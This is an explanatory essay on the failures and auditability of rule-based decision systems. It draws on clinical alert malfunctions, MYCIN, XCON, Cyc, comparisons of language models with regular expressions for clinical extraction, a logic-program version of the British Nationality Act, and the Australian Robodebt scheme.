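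Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for hospitals' computer systems. All but two had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 had four or more a year. The most common causes were software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields, each named by 18 respondents. Users had reported malfunctions at 24 sites, while routine testing had found them at only nine. Eighteen respondents had little or no confidence that their procedures would catch every fault before it reached users. The survey shows that the problem extends well beyond Boston, but because respondents volunteered through a professional mailing list, it doesn't measure how common the problem is.

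### What caused 68 malfunctions

A larger collection of cases came from interviews, surveys and alert records at 14 American sites. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), Wright, Ai and colleagues sorted 68 of these cases by cause.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error in building the rule | 14 | an analyst enters a minimum age of 10 instead of 16 |
| Error in designing the rule | 11 | a rule for all heparins lists only one type |
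| New code or term | 10 | a new brand of an epilepsy drug is missing from the rule |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | importing a rule scrambles its diagnosis codes |
| Moving rules between computer systems | 7 | an untested rule goes live by accident |
| New kind of value | 6 | weights change from pounds to kilograms |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 | a drug classification service returns "false" for everything |
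| Message does not match the logic | 3 | the text names a narrower group of patients than the rule covers |
| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 | nobody turns on the influenza alert for the season |
| Shared component changed | 1 | an edit for one rule breaks another |

These counts help separate failures that began in the rules from those that began earlier. In 28 cases the fault was in the rule's design, construction or message, and a careful reader might have found it. In 20 cases a code, a value or an outside service had changed. The remaining 20 came from defective software or mistakes in handling the rules. The division is rough because omitting a type of heparin from a rule, for example, is a design error, but an auditor would need a full list of the hospital's drug codes to notice it. The sites also reported most cases voluntarily, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

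Wright and colleagues mention real versions of the potassium rule, which expect a numeric result and malfunction when the laboratory sends "specimen hemolyzed", meaning that the red cells have burst. In another case, a laboratory changed the code for its thyroid test from TSH to TSH3, and an alert began recommending the test for patients who had just had it.

Rules fired when they should not have in 33 of the 68 cases and failed to fire in 18. In most of the others, the rule gave the wrong message or action. Failures to fire are probably undercounted, because users reported 37 of the cases and are much more likely to notice an unwanted alert than a missing one. At one hospital, a fault cut off a service that checked whether scans were appropriate. Its alerts stopped for four days and nobody complained. An automatic monitor caught the failure because the count had dropped from over 1,000 alerts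 a day to zero.

### Finding a missing alert

A missing alert leaves nothing to inspect, but a graph of alerts over time may show that many are missing. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of this method on 226 rules at Oregon Health & Science University. One researcher examined five years of graphs and found 21 suspicious patterns. The team confirmed four malfunctions, dismissed eight patterns as expected changes and could not explain the other nine. Neither the analysts who maintained the rules nor the doctors and nurses who used them had noticed any of the four malfunctions.

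One of the four alerts reminded staff to record the height of blood cancer patients, which they needed to calculate chemotherapy doses. The rule applied only to one department in the scheduling system, and the alert stopped when that department became inactive. Another alert was triggered when doctors ordering a blood thinner selected a dummy drug record, but the pharmacy updated a list so that they found the real record instead.

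Kassakian and colleagues also tested whether statistical limits on the counts could replace the expert. The method applied to 154 of the rules and flagged 18 of the 19 the expert had found suspicious, along with 44 the expert had considered normal. A hospital could use it to decide which graphs to examine first. It helps little with an alert that never worked, because the count has no earlier level to fall from. In the 2018 collection, 37 of the 68 malfunctions had been present since the rule went live.

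Later studies have found the same kinds of fault. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine failures involving codes for how a patient takes a drug. Lists of routes often included some that do not carry the drug through the whole body, and the errors caused both false alarms and missed alerts. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight malfunctions in a single alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Most came from errors in designing or building the rule, and the researchers traced them mainly through clinicians' comments and patients' charts.

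An alert can also behave differently when neither the rule nor the codes have changed. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic. One warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match an infection, and a graph showed that staff began dismissing it far more often in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic. The researchers had to interview staff to learn why dismissals had risen, and the interviews suggested several causes, including the end of the clinic's universal masking for COVID-19 at about that time.

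### Extracting facts from notes

When the potassium value is in a doctor's note, a program first has to find it in the text. The older method uses hand-written patterns called regular expressions. A pattern for potassium might look for "potassium" or "K" followed directly by a number. It would find "K 6.4" but miss "potassium up to six point four", and it would wrongly accept "K 6.4 last March, since corrected".

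*Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes*, a 2026 review, describes such rules as transparent and traceable, and they don't need a large set of labelled examples. But notes contain misspellings, abbreviations and many descriptions of the same symptom, so developers keep adding patterns. They also write rules for negation, because "no chest pain" contains the words "chest pain". An auditor can see exactly which words matched, but as with alerts, a phrase that no pattern covers leaves no match to examine.

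Researchers usually score extraction by precision and recall. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, so low precision means many false alarms. Recall is the share of the items present that the program found, so low recall means it missed many of them. The F1 score combines the two into one number, with a maximum of 1.

*Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* (2026) compares hand-written rules with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on clinical notes. The two performed similarly at classifying how a disease behaved. At finding the patient's age at diagnosis, the rules missed about a quarter of the ages, with a recall of 0.78 by note and 0.73 by patient, while GPT-4 had a recall of 1.00. However, a larger share of the ages GPT-4 reported were wrong, and its precision by patient was 0.11 lower. The rules took about two months of full-time work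 to develop for disease behaviour and two more weeks for age, while the GPT-4 prompt took about a day. The researchers still think the rules may be the better choice in a clinic because the rules' reasoning is systematic and visible.

Language models seem to have their clearest advantage where wording varies. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* (2026) tested them on Japanese primary care notes, where they markedly outperformed regular expressions on items that doctors described in many ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model, reached an average F1 of 0.875 without additional training. Gemma 2 27B, an open model, reached 0.906 after further training on 500 notes, but the difference could be due to chance. A clinic can run the open model on its own computers without sending patients' notes elsewhere.

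*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026) compared how often a rule-based method and a language model agreed with human readers of regulatory documents about medical devices. To decide whether a study had used several sites, the rule-based method searched for phrases such as "multiple hospitals" and "multicenter". It agreed with the readers 72% of the time, and the language model agreed 94% of the time. For features of the software, agreement was 37% for the rules and 76% for the language model. The rules did better at identifying the body part a device was for, with 88% against 83%, although the margins of error overlap. Documents probably name a body part in fewer ways than they describe a software feature. The researchers chose the phrases from prior knowledge, so the study tested only simple keyword lists. Rules refined over months might have done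 better.

Carefully fitted rules can still outperform language models. *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients* (2026) describes rules for extracting physical activity, including its type and duration, from remote-care notes. The rules did better than language models on two tasks, partly because the Mistral model often extracted activity that was not in the notes. The study cites two earlier comparisons in which rules also did better on most measures. However, the study's own test set was small, and the researchers had written the rules specifically for these notes.

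These comparisons use human labels as the standard, and people can disagree about what a note means. *PHENO-RAG* (2025) compared patterns, language models and combinations of the two on 100 reports about liver cancer patients. Two physicians labelled every report, and a third settled their disagreements. The comparisons also used older language models (GPT-4 from 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 from 2024), so the results probably understate what current models can do.

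Hand-written patterns suit notes with stable wording and a narrow set of facts, where a developer can study how local staff write and an auditor can check each match. They are less suitable for use at other hospitals. In one of the earlier comparisons that the diabetes study cites, rules transferred less well to new material than language models did, and the diabetes researchers expect that their own rules may have the same weakness. A clinic would have to test the rules on its own notes before adopting them, much as a hospital that receives an Arden module has to rewrite the query between the braces.

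## Missing context, exceptions and the growth of rule sets

A rule set can also fail when every fact in the record is correct. In the best-known case, from McCarthy, a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, and the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. Cholera kills through fluid loss, so the urgent treatment is to replace the fluid, and MYCIN had no rule for that.

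The cholera bacterium, unlike the Legionnaires' bacterium, was on MYCIN's list, so the user saw an ordinary recommendation with no warning. A trace would show a true fact and a suitable antibiotic.

McCarthy explains the gap by listing what MYCIN could hold information about, which included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but not illness, death, doctors or hospitals. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, he points out that MYCIN's rules went straight from facts about the patient to a treatment, without predicting what the treatment would do. A doctor could not ask the program what would happen if the patient took penicillin, or when the patient might go home. The cholera case requires predicting two things that happen at once, because the patient keeps losing fluid while the antibiotic works. McCarthy considered it a major unsolved problem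 to express such everyday knowledge in a formal language.

The example does not show how often MYCIN gave dangerous advice. Its builders designed it for blood infections and meningitis, and a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. McCarthy thought the program did reasonably well if its user had common sense and understood its limits.

### Why nobody can list every exception

MYCIN's builders could have added a rule to replace the fluids of any patient with cholera. That rule would need an exception for patients with kidney failure, who cannot safely take much fluid, and other diseases would need other rules. McCarthy called the difficulty of listing every such exception and condition the qualification problem. His 1980 paper *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars, the oars must be unbroken and fit the rowlocks, and anyone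 who thinks a little longer can add another condition.

The bus-pass rules have the same weakness. They treat 1.5 miles as walking distance, but one child's route may cross a motorway, and another child may have a broken leg. The district could write a rule for each circumstance once somebody had thought of it, but each new rule would need a new question on the form, which every family would have to answer even though it applied to very few of them.

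Default rules reduce this work. Their conclusions hold unless something in the record shows otherwise. Raymond Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980) gives such rules three parts: a condition that must be known to hold, an assumption that must not contradict anything known, and a conclusion. For example, if Tweety is a bird and nothing known rules out that Tweety flies, the program concludes that Tweety flies. If the record later shows that Tweety is a penguin, the program withdraws the conclusion. In ordinary logic, a new fact never removes a conclusion. The school district could write a default rule that a qualifying child gets a pass unless the file shows that the district already pays for a taxi. It could add further exceptions later without changing the general rule.

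Someone still has to specify each exception to a default. A default that an antibiotic is enough would have applied to the cholera patient too, because no rule listed fluid loss as an exception. A system that uses defaults also treats a blank in the record as a sign that nothing is unusual, so if the clerk forgot to enter a child's taxi, the child would get both the taxi and the pass.

Two defaults can also conflict. The textbook example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are pacifists by default and Republicans are non-pacifists by default, Reiter's logic permits either conclusion and gives no way to choose between them. Many engines settle such conflicts by preferring the more specific rule, but neither of these rules is more specific.

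### Overridden drug alerts

The override rate for drug alerts is a rough present-day measure of how often a rule lacks something the clinician knows. A typical alert compares a new prescription with the patient's recorded allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function. The prescriber can override it, usually after giving a reason. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review by Poly and colleagues, found average override rates from 46% to 96%.

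A high override rate does not by itself show that the rules were wrong. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts on about two million prescriptions and found that clinicians overrode 53% of the alerts. Reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate, which suggests that clinicians rightly dismissed a little over a quarter of all the alerts.

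Approval rates varied widely by kind of rule. The reviewers approved 92% of overrides of allergy alerts but only 12% of overrides of kidney-function alerts. An allergy entry often lacks context, such as whether the patient has since taken the drug without trouble or whether the "allergy" was an upset stomach years ago. A kidney alert is based on a recent laboratory result, and clinicians who overrode one had usually missed something.

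Overrides can also do harm. In a 2018 study of 2,448 overridden alerts in intensive care, Wong and colleagues judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug followed about 17 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 3 of every 100 appropriate ones. Pointless alerts probably make inappropriate overrides more common. Ancker and colleagues found in a 2017 study of primary care that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit.

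A hospital can add an exception that silences the allergy alert when the patient has since tolerated the drug. The exception works only if somebody records the tolerance in a field the rule reads, not just in a note. If somebody records it for the wrong drug, the exception silences a warning the patient needed.

### What experts leave out

Knowledge acquisition means turning people's expertise into rules. Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's founders, called it a bottleneck in the late 1970s. The best record of why it is slow comes from R1, a program that John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for Digital Equipment Corporation, which called it XCON.

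Digital let customers choose their own mix of parts for its VAX-11/780 computer, so most orders were unique. An order typically had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives, circuit boards and cables. About one order in five lacked something the machine needed. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. R1 took over both jobs. According to Bobrow and colleagues, three earlier attempts to automate the work had failed, at least partly because it was hard to see how the pieces of a conventional program interacted and hard to add new knowledge.

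*R1* (McDermott, 1980) reports that Digital supported 420 components for this computer, and that a configurer had to know about eight properties of each, such as its voltage or the number of devices it could control. There were also constraints on how to combine them. For example, one master tape drive could serve up to seven slave drives, so an order with more slaves needed an extra part to turn a slave into a master. Circuit boards had an ideal sequence, but the next board in the sequence might need a differently wired slot. The configurer then had to choose between wasting space and departing from the sequence.

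McDermott spent five or six days learning the basics from Digital's staff and read the two manuals repeatedly. The experts could easily describe the main stages of the work. Within each stage, they explained what to do in a form he summarises as "do y, unless z", so he asked for the usual action and then pressed for exceptions. They typically assured him that he had everything.

When R1 began to process orders, its rules lacked some conditions, and the experts who looked at its output asked how it could have done that. Most of the missing conditions seemed obvious once somebody had explained them. McDermott suspected that configurers store what they know in a way that makes it very hard to recall a condition when given only the action. That is a guess about memory, but it fits the method that worked. He showed the experts R1's mistakes, found the rule responsible, and asked what they would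 have done instead and how they would have known to do it. Then he copied the rule and added the missing condition to the copy, a step he called rule splitting.

In five months the program grew from about 250 rules to about 750. McDermott notes in *The Formative Years* that it needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. He had written two parts of the job as fixed procedures instead of rules because the experts swore they had told him everything about those parts, but they were mistaken about those too.

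This way of finding exceptions depends on somebody noticing a wrong answer. In a computer factory, technicians have to fit the parts together using the system's answer, so they notice many errors within weeks. But a family wrongly refused a payment may never learn that a rule lacked a condition.

### R1 at work

In late 1979 Digital gave R1 its 50 most recent orders and had six experts check the results. They found 12 mistakes, ten of which involved finer detail than human configurers worked at. Regular use began in January 1980, and people at Digital expected R1 to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon. But between May and December, the factories reported problems with about 40% of the orders. McDermott attributes this to the test, in which 50 orders covered only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

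The reports fell about evenly into five classes: wrong rules, incomplete rules, faulty stored descriptions of components, faults in the order as typed, and cases where R1 was right and the person reporting the problem was confused. If each report concerned one order, roughly 16% of orders ran into bad rules and another 16% into bad facts about the components or the order.

In July 1980 a factory manager complained about an intended feature of R1 rather than an error. R1 added any missing parts to an order, which was one of the main reasons for building it, but the manager said that this made it less useful. When an order was incomplete, the factory assembled what it could from the listed parts and asked the customer about the rest, so a diagram of the completed machine was no help. Nobody had told McDermott about this practice. He and two colleagues at Digital changed R1 to configure incomplete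 orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without, which took about 50 more rules.

By 1986 the program configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders, as Bobrow and colleagues report, and customers got their machines sooner with fewer parts missing. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reports savings of $25 million a year. Barker and O'Connor, writing in 1989 about Digital's whole family of configuration systems, estimated the net return at more than $40 million a year. A company has reasons to state such figures generously. Even so, at $100,000 each, the 59 people who maintained Digital's expert systems by 1989 would have cost about $6 million a year, so the systems very probably paid for themselves.

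XCON had unusual advantages. Digital designed the parts, so it could identify each one exactly and list its properties in a database. The job had a clear goal, a working machine, and the people who had to build the machine checked the result. McDermott also thought he was lucky to have started with the VAX. The older PDP-11 computers had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints, and he believed XCON would probably never have been adopted at Digital had he begun there. XCON did less well when the company could not supply information. At first it had no information about the customer's room, so it laid every machine out in a straight line and could not work out the length of some cables.

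### From 250 rules to 6,200

The program's size is easy to follow because several people recorded it. Polit's *R1 and Beyond* gives a figure from inside Digital, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the largest figure.

| Date | Rules | Source | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott | first version, for simple orders |
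| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott | special cases added |
| mid-1980 | 500 | McDermott | program rewritten |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott | new tasks and missing knowledge added |
| about 1984 | 2,500 | Polit | all VAX-11 models made in the United States covered |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues | PDP-11 family covered |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues | about half the rules changing each year |

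The last increase is suspiciously large for one year, and the 1986 figure may have been out of date when it was published, but the overall growth is not in doubt.

Exceptions explain only part of the growth. Bobrow and colleagues attribute about half of the rules that Digital had added by 1986 to refinements of the original knowledge. About 35% dealt with new kinds of computer and would not have been needed if Digital had kept selling the same machines. The other 15% extended the job to things such as cables and cabinet layout.

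The number of rules falls only once in the table, because McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in 1980 in a newer version of its programming language. The new language and a simpler design made about 150 rules unnecessary, and the team eliminated about 150 more by removing duplicates, replacing groups of special rules with general ones and simplifying R1's strategies. McDermott was surprised by how much they could cut. He concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to leave a rule base convoluted and harder for its maintainers to understand, and he expected R1 to need rewriting again.

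Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's first maintenance group needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could take over R1. The company later set up a fourteen-week training course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1987, half of the 6,200 rules were changing every year, so the maintainers were altering about 12 rules every working day. Soloway and colleagues report that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change.

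### How one change reaches another rule

A rule often cannot be changed on its own, as two of R1's rules show. Under the first, slightly shortened here, R1 puts a power supply in a cabinet if the cabinet contains a module of any type, there is space for that module's supply, and a supply is available. The second covers a module called a unibus adaptor, which also needs a particular voltage regulator. If the regulator is available, R1 puts both the supply and the regulator in the cabinet.

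Both rules matched when the module was a unibus adaptor. R1's engine then applied the special-case strategy, which chose a rule over another if it matched everything the other matched and something more. So the adaptor got its regulator. But the general rule was still written for "any type", and a reader who saw it alone would misunderstand what R1 did. The rule actually applied to any type not covered by a special rule, and the reader had to find the special rules to discover that.

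Suppose a maintainer adds a condition to the general rule requiring that the cabinet already have a fan. The special rule does not mention the fan, so its conditions no longer include all of the general rule's conditions. The special-case strategy therefore no longer gives it priority, and some other tie-breaker determines which rule fires. An adaptor might now get a power supply without a regulator, even though the maintainer never changed the rule about adaptors and both rules still look correct.

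In 1980 McDermott reported that such side effects were rare and usually stayed within one small group of rules. R1 divided its work into 84 subtasks, which he called contexts, with about eight rules each, and a rule could fire only in its own context. That was a sensible defence, but his evidence came from a program with fewer than 800 rules. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes the same difficulty in another large system, which turned astronomers' proposals into detailed scheduling parameters. Its maintainers struggled to tell what else a new rule would affect.

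Testing does not easily reveal these effects, because exceptions are seldom used. McDermott ran R1 on 20 orders and counted which rules fired, excluding those that only printed results. About 31% fired on every order and 32% never fired. He suspected that 200 orders would have used nearly all of them. Even if R1 had handled all 20 orders correctly, an auditor would have had no evidence that nearly a third of these rules worked.

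In response, Digital began to rewrite XCON in RIME, a new rule language whose name stood for "R1's implicit made explicit". *The Taming of R1* (1986), by van de Brug, Bachant and McDermott, explains that many of XCON's rules both stated a fact about computers and controlled what the program did next, often through an ordering that only their authors understood. RIME gave each rule a declared role, such as proposing a step, ruling one out or carrying one out. It also divided the rules into areas, so that a maintainer could specialise in one part of Digital's products. Soloway and colleagues assessed how far this could make XCON easier to maintain. The design addresses the problem with the fan, because the reason for preferring one step to another becomes a rule that people can read. RIME could not slow the arrival of new products, which accounted for many of the changes.

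### Cyc

XCON's builders collected exceptions for one kind of machine. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a broader project to write down the everyday knowledge whose absence made all such systems brittle. A medical program built on Cyc could in principle look up the fact that people die if they lose too much fluid, even if no medical specialist had thought to mention it.

Cyc's staff wrote this knowledge as statements in formal logic, for example that people stop buying things once they are dead. Most of the statements are defaults. When they conflict over a conclusion, the engine collects the arguments for and against it and compares them. Because no single set of statements can be true everywhere, the staff divided the knowledge into contexts called microtheories. Vampires exist in the microtheory for Dracula stories but not in the one for ordinary life. Microtheories may contradict each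 other as long as each is internally consistent.

Lenat estimated in 1986 that Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 1995, in *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure*, he reported about a million statements and 100 person-years of work. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a history of the project based on archives, puts the total after forty years at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The labour was nearly six times the first estimate, and there were more than a hundred times as many statements as the rules Lenat had predicted, though many of the later statements are simple facts rather than rules.

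Independent tests of Cyc are scarce. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited in 1994 and watched it search a small collection of pictures. When asked for someone relaxing, it found three men in beachwear holding surfboards by connecting relaxation with descriptions staff had entered for the picture. Most of the general questions Pratt had brought were far too hard for it. In 2003 Project Halo, a trial funded by Paul Allen's company Vulcan, had three teams encode about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook and then gave their programs an exam. Encoding cost around $10,000 a page. Cycorp's program scored lowest, partly because the graders found its long explanations hard to follow.

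Cyc did find paying users. The Cleveland Clinic used it to turn medical researchers' questions, such as which heart patients had developed a certain infection after surgery, into precise searches of its records. In his last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus argue that language models are fluent but can be wrong without warning, whereas Cyc can show every step from its premises to its answer. They propose combining the two, with Cyc supplying or checking knowledge for the language model.

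In 2015 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis noted that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and could not do. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos has called the project a catastrophic failure because it needed endless new entries and could not extend itself. Liu reaches a similar verdict after examining Lenat's promises over the decades, including that Cyc would one day learn mostly by reading. Defenders can reply that Cycorp kept much of its work private and that its commercial systems covered their costs, but that privacy also makes the larger claims about Cyc impossible to check.

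The critics have the stronger case about ability. Language models now answer the kind of everyday questions that Cyc's staff spent decades encoding knowledge to answer, and nobody wrote the models' knowledge down statement by statement. Lenat's point about inspection is stronger, because a person can follow one chain of reasoning in Cyc and dispute any line of it. However, reading all 30 million statements at ten seconds each would take one full-time reader about 40 years.

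### More accurate and harder to read

The trade-off is clearest in a smaller system, GARVAN-ES1, which was built in Sydney in the 1980s to write comments on thyroid tests for doctors. *Maintaining an Expert System* (1989), by Paul Compton and his colleagues, reports on four years of its use. Experts accepted 96% of its comments when it entered routine use and 99.7% four years later, by which time the rule base had doubled in size. The last 3.7 percentage points therefore took about as many additions as the first 96. The improvement was well worth having for patients, since the share of bad comments fell from one in 25 to about one in 330, but it at least doubled the work for anyone who had to read the rules.

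Compton's group responded with ripple-down rules, a method based on the idea that experts give exceptions only when they see a case. When the program gets a case wrong, the expert adds an exception beneath the rule that produced the answer. The exception can fire only where the original rule would have, so it cannot affect the rest of the system. The program also stores the case that prompted each rule. It shows this earlier case beside the new one, and the expert picks a feature that distinguishes them.

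This helps an auditor, because every exception comes with the example that justified it. But the general policy on a subject may be spread over many branches, which makes it harder to audit, and the same exception may appear in several places because experts met it under several rules.

A plain list of rules has no such examples, and a large one may change faster than anyone can review it. An auditor who spent ten minutes on each of XCON's 6,200 rules would have needed about six months of full-time work, during which Digital's maintainers would have changed about a quarter of them. Reviewing each change as it was made would have taken about two hours a day. That would have been more practical if the auditor could also find out which other rules each change affected.

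## Benefit decisions made by rule

Benefit decisions ought to suit a rule-based system better than almost anything else, because a legislature has already written, numbered and published the rules. XCON's builders had to get theirs from people who could not recall them all. The failures of benefit systems are also unusually well documented, because courts and official inquiries have examined several of them in detail.

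### The British Nationality Act as a program

In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules without a lawyer's help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) explains that the Act was new, largely self-contained and still free of court decisions. The full translation came to about 500 rules. The group ran about 150 of them, which covered how people acquire citizenship, on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

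The program worked by backward chaining. In a sample session, the user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompts for his date and place of birth, and the user enters 3 May 1983 and the United Kingdom. It then prompts for his father's name. The user types "why", and the program displays the rule it is testing: a child born in the country after the Act took effect is a citizen if a parent is a citizen or is settled there. After several questions about the father, William, the program reports that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1). Its "why" and "how" commands worked like MYCIN's, but a reader could also compare each rule with the section of the Act it came from.

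Missing information caused one of the hardest problems. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The group used Prolog, a programming language that treats anything it cannot prove as false. Nobody knows who a foundling's parents are, so the program could not prove that either of them qualified. It would have concluded that neither did, treated this as showing the contrary, and refused the child citizenship, which was the opposite of the Act's purpose. The group changed the program to ask the user whether neither parent qualified, and only once both had been identified, so that missing information no longer counted as proof. Benefits agencies face the same choice when they decide what to conclude from an unanswered letter.

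The Act also contains terms it does not define, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program assumed that such a condition was met and included it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". This made it obvious that a person still had to decide about Peter's character. Where the Act gave a minister discretion, the group wrote a separate rule that applied only if the minister had decided to use that discretion.

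The group never meant to build a working service and tested the program on only a few real and invented people. The program is good evidence that rules can reproduce the structure of a statute, but it provides little evidence of how such a program would perform on thousands of real files.

### Open texture

The term "good character" has open texture, meaning that its application to new cases is not settled in advance. The standard example is a rule banning vehicles from a park, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used in a 1958 debate with Lon Fuller. Schauer explains that, for Hart, a rule has a core of clear cases surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. A car is clearly a vehicle, but a bicycle may not be. Fuller doubted that the words could settle even the clear cases without considering the rule's purpose. His counterexample was a working army truck that local people want to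 mount in the park as a war memorial.

Bench-Capon's *Open Texture and Argumentation* describes an invented benefit for pensioners whose home is "hard to heat". A program built from this rule asks the user whether the claimant is a pensioner, where he lives, and whether that home is hard to heat. The user answers yes to the last question, and the program awards the money. The program leaves the only difficult question to the user, who may not know how the courts have answered it. The courts might have held, for example, that any home with someone over eighty in it is hard to heat.

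A programmer could avoid the question by testing something easier to measure, such as the heating bill. Bench-Capon and Marek Sergot rejected this approach in the 1980s because it imposes a reading that a court might not accept. They proposed storing the reasons for and against applying the term and letting a person decide. This keeps the doubt visible, but the agency must still pay someone to decide every doubtful case, an expense it usually wants to cut.

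Philip Leith, a legal scholar who attacked the Imperial College work in 1986, thought the problem went much deeper than vague wording. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) argues that statutes have no agreed core for a programmer to copy, because law develops through confrontation between rival readings. The barristers he and John Morison interviewed valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the statutes, worried constantly about the facts, and thought that nearly every result depended on the judge. Leith finds it ludicrous to imagine opponents in court each waving a printout that shows them winning. He considers the systems that were sold as working to be little better than "a list of boxes to tick".

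Leith was a party to this dispute, and some of his criticism does not apply to what Sergot and colleagues attempted. They had stated that they were only applying written rules to individual cases, not trying to simulate legal reasoning, and many benefit decisions depend on dates, ages and amounts that nobody disputes. His point about facts is stronger. A barrister can challenge the other side's facts, but most benefit claims never reach a judge, so the agency's version usually stands. The danger is that the agency will then replace a fact it lacks with one that is easier to get, as with the heating bill, and as Australia did with people's incomes.

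### Robodebt

Australia pays several benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the government looked for past overpayments by comparing the income people had reported with their tax records. The tax records usually gave a total for a longer period, often a year, so the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights.

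Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly reporting no income each time. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which the system averages to $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by half of any fortnightly income above $150, the system calculates that she should have received $425 less each fortnight, which is half of $850. Over her 13 fortnights on benefit, that adds up to a debt of $5,525, although she actually owes nothing.

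Suppose that a man earned $1,000 every fortnight but hid this income during the half of the year he was on benefit. His tax record also shows $26,000, and he really does owe $5,525. The totals are identical, so a rule can tell the two cases apart only if it also uses the dates when each person earned the money.

People on benefits are especially likely to have earnings like the woman's. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the Royal Commission into the scheme, gives students as an example in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation). The tax year and the academic year do not coincide, so a student's yearly total can mix months of full-time work with months of study.

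The average was provisional at first. The person was asked to explain the discrepancy, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier. If they gave no adequate explanation, the system used the average to calculate the debt. The Nationality Act group had taken care that missing information about a foundling's parents would not count against the child, whereas under Robodebt missing records counted against the person, who had to disprove the debt.

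The rule was unlawful as well as wrong about the data, and these were separate faults. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia declared such debts invalid where the government had relied only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person earned a steady amount. Parliament could have passed a law allowing averages, which would have made the woman's debt lawful but not correct. For someone with perfectly steady pay, the average would have been accurate, but the government still needed evidence that the pay was steady.

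The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that the scheme continued despite legal advice against it and many tribunal decisions rejecting averaging.

### What the Royal Commission found

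The Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission's account, which the 2026 judgment reproduces in part, shows that officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A policy adviser warned that the resulting debts might be wrong. In February 2015 a paper for ministers included the department's advice that the plan would need new legislation.

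By 3 March the proposal being prepared for Cabinet no longer contained that warning. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. The department's own lawyers had already found the conflict with the Act, which an auditor could also have found by comparing the Act with the code.

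The tribunal that heard appeals against benefit decisions also repeatedly identified the fault. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the system kept issuing the same kind of debt to others. The tribunal did not routinely publish these first-level decisions, so the next person could not easily cite them. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends a system for bringing such rulings to senior officials and a way to publish the important ones.

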